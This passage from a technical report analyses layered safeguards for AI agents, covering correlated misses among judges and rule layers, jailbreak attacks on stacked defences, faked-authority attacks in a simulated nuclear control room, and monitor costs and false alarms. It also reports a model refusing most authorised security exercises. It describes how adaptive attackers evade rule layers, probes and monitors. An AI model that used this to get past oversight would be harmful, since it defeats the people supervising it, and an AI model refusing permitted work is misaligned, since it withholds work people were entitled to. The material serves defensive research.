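Multiplying the individual miss rates predicted the joint miss rate well for the rule layer and the Opus judge. For the two judges, the actual joint miss rate was almost five times the prediction. Applying the two-layer formula to the counts gives a correlation of about −0.02 between the rule layer and Opus and about 0.43 between the two judges. These figures count an escalation to a person as a catch, a choice that also affects several of Yang's other results.

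Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges but in none of the four pairs that combined a judge with the rule layer. Using a second judge from another company made little difference to the correlation. Yang also ran a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of cases, and its misses were correlated with those of every other judge.

Yang then measured directly what an extra layer caught. With escalations counted as misses, each possible trio of the four judges missed 19 to 32 cases. Adding the rule layer caught 17 to 28 of those cases, while adding the fourth judge caught 0 to 13. All four judges together still missed 19 cases. The rule layer with any single judge missed 7 to 14, although the rule layer alone was no more accurate than a typical judge.

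A layer can also improve without improving the stack. Adding a set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, again with escalations counted as misses. But when Yang combined the improved layer with any three judges, the stack missed the same cases as before, because those judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

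Joint miss rates are hard to compare between stacks whose layers differ in accuracy. Yang therefore converts each rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, which is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. If *J* is the observed joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, this number is

*n* = ln *J* / ln *g*.

For two layers, *g* is √(*p*₁*p*₂). Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 10.54% of cases and jointly missed 5.18%, so

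*n* = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 ≈ 1.32.

The two judges together protected about as well as one and a third independent layers. The rule layer and Opus were equivalent to 2.06 independent layers, slightly more than two, because seven cases got past both when eight would be expected if their misses were independent.

The scale can overstate the value of a weak second layer. Two layers that miss exactly the same cases score 1, but a pair can score higher even when the second layer catches nothing the first one misses, if the second is much less accurate. Suppose one check misses 5% of cases and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses. The joint miss rate is still 5%, but the geometric mean of the two miss rates is about 15.8%, so the formula gives 1.62.

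Yang therefore reports a floor beside each result. The floor is the score a stack would get if its most accurate layer caught everything that any layer caught, and it is

ln(*p*ₘᵢₙ) / ln *g*,

where *p*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest miss rate in the stack. A score of 1.62 means nothing if the floor is also 1.62. Haiku and Opus have equal miss rates and a floor of 1.00, so their score of 1.32 reflects a real, though modest, contribution from the second judge.

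Pairs of judges score between 1.21 and 1.57, and pairs that include the rule layer score between 1.80 and 2.13, whether escalations count as catches or misses. The gap between the two kinds of pair is more informative than any single score, because some scores are based on only a few shared misses.

### Unfamiliar cases and deliberate attacks

Yang's test favoured the rule layer. Yang developed the software that includes the layer, and the software's project also produced all three sets of test cases. The team had tuned the rules on one set and added rules after finding failures in another. The layer missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of these two sets. It missed 52.9% in the third, which covered areas that the standard rules did not target, such as cloud identities and software supply chains.

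Independence helps much less when a layer misses 53% of cases, because that layer still lets through about 53% of whatever its partner misses. A firm whose agent does unusual work should therefore expect less from a ready-made set of rules than Yang's overall figures suggest, even if the rules and the judge have entirely different weaknesses.

Yang also ran the rule layer and three Claude judges on risky commands that another research team had collected. Every layer missed most of the cases. When escalations counted as misses, the pairs with the rule layer scored a little under halfway between their floors and full independence, whereas in the first test they had been nearly independent. The pairs of judges were again closer to their floors.

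Even in the main test, Yang detected no correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges', but this does not establish that they are independent. A correlation is hard to detect when shared misses are rare. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.31 to 10.02. That range includes both independence (a ratio of 1) and a tenfold increase in the odds that one check misses when the other has missed. Yang set a standard for demonstrating independence before collecting the new judge results, and no pair met it.

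A more serious limit for security is that the rates were measured on a fixed collection of cases, with nobody trying to defeat the stack. An attacker would look for cases unlike those, and one who knows the rules can write actions that match none of them. The rule layer then misses every attack, so the joint miss rate equals the judge's miss rate on those attacks. The attacker can also word the actions to mislead the judge.

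### Some cases are hard for every layer

Two judges may miss the same cases because they share a flaw. For instance, they may have learned from similar text or follow the same badly written instructions. Even without a shared flaw, they may miss the same cases because some cases are harder than others.

The idea comes from research on software reliability. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, credit Eckhardt and Lee with showing in 1985 that programs developed independently for the same job fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. All the programs receive the same inputs, and an input that defeats one team's program is more likely to be difficult for the others too. This makes it less likely that one program will work when another fails, which is what engineers had hoped to gain by having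 separate teams write them.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 90% of harmful payments are easy to recognise, and two judges each miss 5% of them. The other 10% are hard to recognise, and each judge misses 60% of those. On any given payment, whether one judge misses it doesn't affect whether the other does.

| | Share of harmful payments | Each judge misses | Both judges miss |
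|---|---|---|---|
| Easy payments | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard payments | 10% | 60% | 36% |
| All payments | 100% | 10.5% | 3.8% |

Each judge misses 10.5% overall, the same rate as Haiku and Opus, so multiplying the judges' rates gives a joint miss rate of 1.1%. The true rate is 3.8%. Multiplying gives the right answer within each row but not for the total, because most of the payments that get past the first judge are hard ones.

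In general, if two layers find the same cases difficult to the same degree, their joint miss rate is

*p*² + *V*,

where *p* is the average miss rate and *V* is the variance of the miss probability from case to case. If all cases are equally hard, *V* is zero and multiplication works. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* puts it for programs, the problem grows with the variation in difficulty.

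The cases that one layer tends to miss may not be the ones the other tends to miss. When the layers differ, the covariance of their miss probabilities replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that building programs by different methods reduces the chance of simultaneous failure, and could in theory make it lower than if the programs failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to security and recommend that each layer be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others.

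The remedy depends on why the judges miss the same cases. If two judges share a flaw in their instructions, a firm can rewrite the instructions for one of them. If a case is hard because the evidence is missing, another judge with the same evidence will probably miss it too. A perfectly forged invoice is such a case for the office agent. Judges from two companies can both read it and find nothing wrong, but a simple program can catch it by comparing the account number with the supplier register.

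Yang tried to estimate how much of the judges' shared failure came from the difficulty of the cases. Yang scored each case by how many other checks missed it, then measured how much correlation remained among cases with similar scores. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess shared misses, depending on which checks supplied the score and how Yang counted escalations. That range is too wide to establish how much difficulty contributed. The score also measures difficulty only roughly, so the unexplained part doesn't prove that the judges share a flaw.

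### Seven safeguards against jailbreaks

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied a stack in which an attacker did adapt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and used automated attacks to seek answers to 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were:

- two filters that look for unusual text in a prompt;
- a guard model, which is a separate classifier for prompts and replies;
- two activation probes that read different stages of the model's processing;
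- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse;
- a method that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and chooses an answer by majority.

They point out that "fail together" can mean three things, and that a result for one does not predict the others:

| What fails together | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against the same harmful request | Attack each safeguard separately, using a different prompt for each |
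| Safeguards against the same prompt | Send one prompt to every safeguard |
| The assembled stack | Attack all the safeguards while they run together |

The two-layer formula requires measuring both layers on the same prompt. If an attacker needs one prompt to defeat the filter and a different one to defeat the guard model, both safeguards have failed on the request, but the attacker may have no prompt that defeats both.

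#### Separate attacks on the same request

Excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran their attack several times against the model with no safeguards, and the results of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. Pairs of safeguards were therefore no more alike in this experiment than repeated runs without any, so their correlations are not evidence of a common weakness.

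Some requests were easy to get the model to answer whichever safeguard was in use, which explains much of the apparent similarity between the safeguards' failures. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unguarded model removed 71% of the average correlation between the safeguards. Some correlation remained, so this does not show that the safeguards failed independently.

#### The same prompt for every safeguard

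Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. One filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single prompt. The guard model blocked 786.

The other probe shows how the first premise of the multiplication argument can fail. On ordinary prompts, it scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 93% of the time, and it blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests. But it blocked none of 300 prompts from the attack that adapted to it, because they all scored below its blocking threshold. A developer who multiplied the probe's 11% miss rate on plain requests by another layer's miss rate would have overestimated the stack's protection against this attacker.

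#### Attacks on the assembled stack

Without the guard model, attacks on the remaining six safeguards together succeeded 57% of the time. The best of the six alone let through 65% of attacks, so adding the other five helped somewhat. But Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted a success rate of only 47%, based on the requests on which all six failed when run separately. The combination therefore achieved less than half of the expected improvement over the best single safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and attacks succeeded against each pair at least as often as against its better member alone.

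The stack let through 2.3% of attacks with the guard model included, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. The difference is too small to show that the other six layers helped. The guard model did worse against a second kind of automated attack, which succeeded 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many attempts.

Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, the study's two targets, date from 2023 and are much weaker than the models in current agents. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna partly because its safeguards fail often enough to reveal a pattern. On the better-defended Llama 2, attacks on the unguarded model succeeded so rarely that correlations between repeated runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. The study also covered only single-prompt jailbreaks, so its success rates are not reliable estimates for agents that use tools. Its finding that testing safeguards separately can overstate how well a stack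 works is more likely to apply to such agents, because the overstatement comes from safeguards interacting and attackers adapting to the combination.

### When the model changes what a safeguard catches

A safeguard in the agent's software depends on what the agent gives it to inspect. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The study simulated the control room of a nuclear power plant, with five agents as the operators, one of them a safety adviser. Attackers sent messages over up to ten turns, posing, for instance, as a manager or an equipment supplier. An attack succeeded if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions, so the result did not depend on a judge's reading of the conversation.

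The researchers ran the simulation with and without a stack of ten guardrails, which included authority checks, a two-person rule and a limit on how fast one sender could send messages. In the setting with the largest effects, the same stack had opposite results with two models:

| Model behind all five agents | Successful attacks without guardrails | With guardrails | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13 of 72 (18.1%) | 1 of 72 (1.4%) | −16.7 points |
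| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 72 (33.3%) | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | +9.8 points |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails respond to structured output, such as formal action requests and citations of procedures. Claude Haiku seems to have written more of its harmful turns in ordinary prose, which the guardrails could not classify. If so, the guardrails' miss rate depended partly on the model's writing style. That would explain why the guardrails helped less with Haiku, but not why attacks succeeded more often with them than without them.

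The increase may be chance, since it amounts to seven sessions out of 72 and the researchers ran each model with a single random seed. The effect of the guardrails also changed direction between settings for each model. They raised the success rate for GPT-5.4-mini by 5.6 points in another setting and lowered it for Haiku by 4.9 points in a third. Averaged over all four settings, the changes were −6.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini and +2.1 for Haiku. There is reasonable evidence that the stack helped one model more than the other, but only weak evidence that it harmed either.

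The safety adviser is a clearer example of a shared weakness. It ran on the same model as the operators it was supposed to check. When that model was Claude Haiku, attackers who faked authority got the adviser to approve many requests that the GPT-5.4-mini adviser rejected. An adviser that shares the operators' model is likely to accept the same messages they do, much as Yang's judges tended to miss the same actions.

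Lee and colleagues also replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models. Each model failed against 9% to 12% of them. Fifty attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. They conclude that the models' weaknesses hardly overlap and that a panel of different models might stop attacks that a single model would allow.

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. If the four models had failed independently at their measured rates, about 55 attacks would have defeated at least one of them, and almost certainly none would have defeated all four. The observed pattern is close to this, and some of it may also reflect luck in individual runs. Lee and colleagues did not report replaying all the attacks against the same model twice, the comparison Alotaibi and Ahmed used to separate differences between safeguards from variation between runs. No one tested the proposed panel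 either, and its vetoes would change how each session unfolded.

### Overlap with the ecosystem level

Yang, Alotaibi and Ahmed, and Lee and colleagues all tested safeguards at the model and agent levels, so their correlations cannot be applied to a registry, an identity system or a bank's monitoring. Koc and colleagues compared ClawHub's three scanners, but all three work at the ecosystem level, so the comparison does not show whether a registry catches the malicious skills that an agent's own checks would miss.

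Safeguards at different levels may miss fewer of the same cases than two judges would, because they have different evidence, as a firm's judge and a payment network do. But a single £900 payment on a false invoice may look ordinary to both, so both could miss it. To measure the overlap, researchers would need to follow the same harmful cases through the firm's records and the network's.

### What a correlated layer still adds

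The correlation between judges is sometimes taken as a reason not to use a second one. Alotaibi and Ahmed answer that correlation shrinks the gain from a layer without removing it. If *p*₁ is the first layer's miss rate and *q* is the share of its misses that the second layer also misses, adding the second layer lowers the joint miss rate by

*p*₁(1 − *q*).

A second layer helps whenever it catches anything the first one missed, even if the two tend to miss the same cases. Claude Opus missed 59 of Yang's 560 harmful actions, and Haiku caught 30 of those, which cut the misses roughly in half. If their misses were independent, we would expect Haiku to catch about 53. The rule layer caught 52 of the same 59.

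The reply holds only where either layer can block on its own, so it does not apply to a cascade. It also assumes that adding a layer leaves the other layers and the incoming cases unchanged. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, all four pairs of safeguards lost their advantage over the better member of the pair when the attacker adapted to them. A second judge is likely to keep more of its value against ordinary mistakes, because they do not adapt. For a firm that already has one judge and can add one more check, rules are still a better choice than a second judge on Yang's figures, as long as they cover the kind of work its agent does.

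## What extra layers cost in time, computation and human review

In Yang's test, a second judge caught about half of the harmful actions that the first had missed. To get that protection, a firm has to pay for another model call, wait for the verdict, keep the judge's instructions up to date and deal with whatever it flags. Who bears these costs depends on where the safeguard sits:

| Cost | Model level | Agent level | Ecosystem level |
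|---|---|---|---|
| Delay per action | Users wait for the provider's classifiers | The firm's tasks wait for judges and approvals | Payments and new add-ons wait for clearance |
| Tokens and computation | The provider | The deploying firm, unless the provider absorbs it | The registry, bank or platform |
| Engineering upkeep | The provider retrains models and classifiers | The firm maintains rules, permissions and sandboxes | The operator, and every service that has to support the scheme |
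| Human attention | The provider's reviewers | Employees who approve actions, and security staff | Fraud teams, registry reviewers, and publishers who appeal |

Who pays for a safeguard can change without any change to the safeguard itself. The judge in Claude Code's auto mode uses extra tokens for every action it reviews. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for those tokens, and it planned to do the same for businesses that use Claude through its API or a cloud platform. Subscribers may still pay for the judge through the price of their plan, but they no longer save money by turning it off.

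Safeguards at the ecosystem level also burden people who didn't choose them. For example, when a payment network holds payments to new payees for review, honest suppliers wait longer for their money.

### Delay per action

A check that runs before each action slows the agent every time. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) gives timings for rule checks, and *AgentRedBench* (2026) gives them for a small classifier that scans tool results. *StepGuard* (2026) and *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cover guard models that review proposed actions. The guard in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) also sends feedback to the agent, which then revises its plan.

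| Check | Published | Typical added delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks | July 2026 | 0.11–0.26 milliseconds per call | *Autonomous Topology Mutation* |
| Classifier with 142 million parameters, on an ordinary processor | June 2026 | 39 milliseconds per tool result | *AgentRedBench* |
| Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters | July 2026 | 0.15 seconds per step | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| StepGuard | August 2026 | 0.60 seconds per call | *StepGuard* |
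| Agent-Sentry's judge, with 35 billion parameters | March 2026 | 1.2 seconds per call | Sequeira and colleagues |
| Safety Sentry | July 2026 | 1.57 seconds per step | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| Guard with feedback | June 2026 | 5.10 seconds per step | *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* |

The teams used different hardware and tasks, so small differences in their timings mean little. Even so, the guard with feedback takes about 20,000 times as long as the slowest rule check. Some of its delays were much longer than its average, up to 24 seconds for a step, usually because the agent had a lot of text to process and had used all its attempts to fix the plan.

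How noticeable the delay is depends on the agent's speed. StepGuard's checks took only 7% of total task time, while Safety Sentry's added 42% to an agent that needed 3.75 seconds per step. The delay from the same safeguard can also vary widely between models. *MENTOR* (2026) reports that in tests from October 2026, the guard DynaGuard added about 2.4 seconds per tool call with Llama 3.1 and 46 seconds with Qwen3.6. Safeguards that enforce rules aren't always quick. For example, Progent, the policy system in Agent-Sentry's comparison, added 30 seconds per call with Llama 3.1.

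Most research on defences leaves out at least some of this information. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) sorted 92 papers by what they report:

| Reported in the paper | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Security, delay, utility and cost together | 18 (19.6%) |
| Mainly security and utility | 23 (25.0%) |
| Mainly security and computing cost | 15 (16.3%) |
| Cost only in qualitative or theoretical terms | 36 (39.1%) |

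The survey's examples range from a defence that takes 0.06 milliseconds to a forensic system that takes about half an hour. Shahriar and colleagues warn that such figures can't be used to rank the systems because they come from different tasks and hardware. They also conclude that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens, but this is hard to establish without comparable measurements.

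A more expensive judge does not always catch more bad runs. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on programming tasks in which the agent starts to misbehave at a known step. Claude Opus 4 cost 50 times as much as GPT-4.1 mini but caught slightly fewer of the bad runs, 93% compared with 95%.

### Tokens and money

Safeguards that add similar amounts to the cost of a task can raise it by very different percentages. *AgentBouncer* (November 2026) describes a system that reviews the operating-system requests made by a programming agent's commands and asks a judge about the critical ones. It added $0.0036 per task, or 38%. *AgentGuard* (September 2026) adds rules learned from past failures to the agent's instructions, which raised the cost of a task from $0.158 to $0.162, or 2.5%. Both safeguards cost less than half a cent per task. The percentages differ because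 the agent in the AgentBouncer test cost only about one cent per task without the safeguard.

The number of calls to the judge affects overhead more than the price of each call. AgentBouncer's judge made 7.8 decisions per task, and the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60. In the same test, AgentSentinel, a rival system, made 63.7 model calls per task and raised the cost by 364%.

Each call also costs more as the judge reads more text, as *ScopeJudge* (2026) points out. Suppose every step adds *k* tokens to the record of a task, and the judge rereads the whole record at each of *n* steps. It reads a total of

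*k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. For 20 steps of 500 tokens each, that is 105,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 if the judge reads only the latest step. *MENTOR* gives input prices of $0.40 per million tokens for GPT-4.1 mini and $2.00 for GPT-4.1. At those prices, reading the full record costs about 4 cents per task with the smaller model and 21 cents with the larger. Both are older models, and prices fall quickly, so a firm should redo this sum with current ones.

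An extra layer needs less computation when it can reuse earlier processing. Both stages of Claude Code's judge receive the same text apart from the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first's processing. Giving the judge less to read can also help. Anthropic found that its judge did worse on overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results.

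Providers can also save computation by using probes that read the model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which a probe screened traffic for a language-model classifier. Together they kept most of the classifier's performance and used little more computation than the probe alone. Perez and Sharma's fortyfold saving came partly from the same idea.

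### Upkeep

Rules use almost no computation, but someone has to write them. *TACT-Bench* (November 2026) compares rules compiled from a written policy with a judge that works through a checklist. The rules needed no model calls, while the judge needed 0.91 per conversation. In one test, the judge wrongly blocked 8.2% of harmless actions and the rules blocked none. But the rules blocked only three of 232 actions in total, so the test doesn't show that they stop as much harm as the judge.

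*TACT-Bench* treats writing the rules as a one-time task, which is optimistic for a working firm. If the office agent gains access to a new payment service, someone has to decide what it may do there and test the new rules. Anthropic likewise calls sandboxes high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

People who tire of managing permissions may write rules that are too broad. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own permission rules, and many of those rules let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a manager at Garner Health, a 550-employee company, who found permission management tedious before the firm adopted auto mode. Anthropic picked the customer, so the quote is weak evidence about the product, but the complaint is plausible.

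### The cost of a cascade

The cost formula for a two-check cascade extends to a third check, such as a person. Suppose a rule layer costs *c*₁ per action and passes a share *r*₁ to a judge, which costs *c*₂ per case. The judge passes a share *r*₂ of those cases to a person, who costs *c*₃ per case. The expected cost per action is

*c*₁ + *r*₁*c*₂ + *r*₁*r*₂*c*₃.

In a hypothetical example, a large company's office agents carry out a million actions a year. The rule layer sends 10% of them to the judge, which sends 5% of those to a human reviewer. Each human review takes two minutes and costs £1.

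| Check | Price per case | Cases | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | £0.0001 | 1,000,000 | £100 |
| Judge | £0.002 | 100,000 | £200 |
| Person | £1 | 5,000 | £5,000 |

The total is £5,300, or about half a penny per action, and nearly all of it pays for people's time. A judge at half the price would save £100, while one that escalated half as many cases would save £2,500. The second would be worth buying even at ten times the current price, provided it missed no more harm.

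Replacing the prices in the formula with seconds gives the average delay. Agent-Sentry's judge takes 1.2 seconds and reviews 3.1% of actions, so it should add about 0.07 seconds to a task with two actions. Sequeira and colleagues report a total of 0.073 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds when the judge reviews every action. The few tasks that reach the judge still wait 1.2 seconds per review, and a payment that needs a person's approval may wait until the next morning.

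#### Passing on too little

The company could cut its costs by making the rule layer pass on fewer cases. Suppose 100 of the million actions are harmful, and the later checks catch every harmful action that reaches them:

| Share passed on | Harmful actions missed | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | £5,300 |
| 2% | 25 | £1,140 |

The change saves £4,160 and lets through 20 more harmful actions, which is £208 saved per action. If the average harmful action costs the company more than that, the change loses the company money overall. The saving may also be smaller than the table shows, because the remaining cases will be more suspicious and the judge may escalate a larger share of them.

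*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) gives a procedure for handling this kind of trade-off. The procedure uses a simple statistical model of the available classifiers to decide which one to consult next and when another answer is no longer worth the resources it requires.

None of this helps if the cheap check is bad at its job. Felicia and colleagues built a cascade in which 847 text patterns decided the clear cases and a judge decided the uncertain ones. They tested it on 108 runs in which the agent misbehaved and 108 in which it did not:

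| | Bad runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Judge alone | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% |

The cascade did worse than the judge on both counts, and it caught fewer bad runs than the patterns did. The patterns could either clear or block an action, so the judge could not correct either kind of mistake. Claude Code's first stage, by contrast, cannot block an action on its own.

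### Checks before, alongside and after an action

A firm can also reduce delay by letting the agent continue while a check runs, or by checking its work later. But some harm may already have happened by the time a problem is flagged.

| When the check runs | Delay | Harm before a flag can stop it | Suitable work for the office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The full length of the check | None from that action | Payments and outgoing email |
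| Alongside the agent's work | None, unless the agent has to wait for the verdict | Whatever the agent does in the meantime | Reading invoices and drafting replies |
| After the task | None | Possibly all of it | Looking for patterns in a month of payments |

At the speeds reported in *SAFETY SENTRY*, a check that starts alongside an action would finish about two seconds before the agent's next step was ready, so it would add no delay. But if the action were a payment, the money would already have been sent. The software could let the agent read and draft without waiting for checks, but hold any payment until all outstanding checks had finished.

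A monitor has less time to catch some kinds of attack than others. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. The benchmark contains about 6,200 records of agents at work, completed by a language model. The median window was ten messages when a user had divided a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, but two for prompt injection, which leaves little time for a check that runs alongside the agent.

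Even ten messages didn't help much. All the monitors were poor at raising their first flag inside the window when the user had divided the task, although several were good at telling harmful records from harmless ones overall.

The window can also end too late. In one of the benchmark's examples, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the stolen passwords, and passes stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 60 would count as on time, but the victims would already have lost their passwords.

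Felicia and colleagues measure timing as the share of detections that come within three steps of the agent's first bad action. The share was 89% for their judge and 23% for the text patterns, which is no better than picking a step at random. The patterns scored low mostly because they had already raised a false alarm over harmless code. Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors in general are unsuited to real-time oversight, but two sets of rules are too little evidence for that. Some rules also act in time by design, such as one that blocks every payment to an unknown account before it goes through.

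### When harm is rare, most flags are false

Suppose the large company's agents again take a million actions, 100 of them harmful. A judge that detects 99% of harmful actions and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch 99 of the harmful actions, but it would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 100 would be right, and checking them all at two minutes each would take a reviewer more than eight weeks of full-time work.

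Better detection would hardly change this, because only one harmful action is being missed. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false alarms, and 9% of the flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flags to be correct.

The company could instead send the flags to a second judge. If that judge also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, only about 100 false alarms would remain. But false alarms can overlap, just as misses can, because some harmless actions look dangerous to any judge. If the second judge wrongly confirmed 30% of the first judge's false alarms, a person would still have to read about 3,000.

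Felicia and colleagues estimate that 60% of their judge's flags would be correct if 8.1% of runs were bad. If one run in 10,000 were bad, as in the company's example, about 0.2% of the flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at false-alarm rates of up to 10%. At 10%, a monitor would flag 100,000 of every million harmless records.

The data company Snowflake offers a rare look at what the flags contain in practice. Snowflake ran a detector for dangerous agent activity on its own internal data and reviewed 610 of the sessions it flagged:

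| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 (3.4%) |
| Candidate detection | 2 (0.3%) |
| Needs more context | 26 (4.3%) |
| Authorised work | 561 (92.0%) |

If every unsettled case proved to be a real detection, 8% of the flags would be right. Most of the other flags were on legitimate jobs that involve the same steps as an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. To tell these jobs from attacks, reviewers had to look at the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome, which takes far longer than reading one command.

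Snowflake is reporting on a product it is developing, and it says the figures don't measure accuracy in production. The reviewers examined only sessions that the detector had flagged, so the results don't show how many harmful sessions it missed. Snowflake also doesn't give the total number of sessions, so readers can't calculate the false-alarm rate.

Counts of blocked actions are just as easy to misread. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked an action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and takes this as evidence that the judge is useful. But at the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured on its own staff, a session with 26 harmless actions would still have a 10% chance of at least one block.

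A firm can reduce the time it takes to review each flag. Llama Guard returns little more than "safe" or "unsafe", so a reviewer must examine the whole case. Safety Sentry also gives a reason and, when it is unsure, a question for the user. *SAFETY SENTRY* doesn't measure how much time this saves people, but in the cascade example a minute of a reviewer's time costs as much as 250 calls to the judge.

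Auto mode keeps most false alarms from reaching the user. When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The software asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A mistaken block usually leads to one retry, but the user may never learn about an attack that the judge stopped at the first attempt.

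## How extra layers make an agent less useful

A false alarm costs a reviewer a couple of minutes, but it costs the firm more if the agent never finishes the job. Safeguards can spoil legitimate work in four ways:

| Loss | Example with the office agent | What the employee sees |
|---|---|---|
| Task refused | The model won't draft a staff warning about invoice fraud | A refusal at the start |
| Task interrupted | A judge blocks the ninth of twelve payments, and the agent gives up | Half-finished work |
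| Information withheld | A filter removes an invoice because it says "pay immediately" | A finished job that may be wrong |
| Task ruled out by design | The agent may not pay anyone once it has read an outside email | The same failure every time |

Refusals are the easiest loss of usefulness to count. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that measures security skills. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused 90.6% of attempts, so it solved nearly every exercise it didn't refuse. At those rates, a team with permission to test its own systems would get about ten times as much done with the older model. OpenAI gives some verified customers wider access, so the refusal rate may depend partly on the account used.

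Interruptions do the most damage when the agent can't recover from them. In the tests of *AgentGuard*, three reviewers found that 55 of 300 programming runs had lost useful work. The paper attributes this to agents abandoning feasible work after a guardrail blocks an action. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that helps the agent continue by giving a reason for each block, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

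*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that carry out physical tasks and linked unfinished tasks directly to false alarms. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. It completed 59.20% with a guardrail whose false-alarm rate was 2.68%, but only 45.15% with one whose rate was 26.76%. Adding a camera image to the second guardrail's input cut its false-alarm rate to 18.12% and raised completion to 50.67%. The guardrail also let more attacks through with the image, so the gain in usefulness came partly from weaker security.

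### How false alarms add up

If a check wrongly stops a share *f* of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it stops a task of *n* actions at least once is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

A check that wrongly flags 0.5% of actions stops 63% of 200-action tasks. Few tasks are that long. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected about 2,500 records of agent runs. They averaged 10 steps on a biology benchmark and 33 on a command-line benchmark, and the longest reached 200.

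More layers make this worse. Suppose each layer misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless ones, all independently, and any layer may block:

| Layers | Harmful actions missed | 10-action tasks stopped | 33-action tasks stopped | 200-action tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 15% | 63% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 28% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14% | 39% | 95% |

An action gets through only if no layer flags it, so adding a layer can only lower the stack's miss rate and can only raise its false-alarm rate. In the table, the third layer catches another 0.9% of harmful actions and stops another 11% of 33-action tasks. To stop no more than 10% of 200-action tasks, the whole stack would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per action.

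For two layers with false-alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the combined rate is

*f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁₂,

where *f*₁₂ is the share of harmless actions that both flag. Overlap therefore helps with false alarms, although it hurts with misses. The ideal pair would miss different harmful actions and flag the same harmless ones. Such pairs are probably rare, because a layer that looks for different signs of danger will tend to make different mistakes about harmless actions too. The combined rate can also exceed expectations, as it did for Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which refused 83% of harmless requests where they had predicted 60%.

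In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across tasks. *TRACE* (2026) found that most came from mistaking security-related words, such as "disarm", for actual violations, so tasks that use such words will trigger them repeatedly. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% per action on a tenth of tasks and zero on the rest. The average is still 0.5%, but the check now stops only 10% of 200-action tasks, compared with 63% if the rate were the same for every task. That 10% includes nearly every task in the affected tenth. A firm that looked only at the average might not notice that its security staff could hardly use the agent.

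### AgentDojo and utility under attack

Much of the evidence on what prompt-injection defences cost comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates banking, travel booking, office work and messaging on Slack, with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. The agent works through each task with tools that change the simulated environment, and the benchmark produces three scores:

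- clean utility, the share of user tasks completed with no attack present;
- utility under attack, the share completed when the material the agent reads contains a planted instruction;
- attack success rate.

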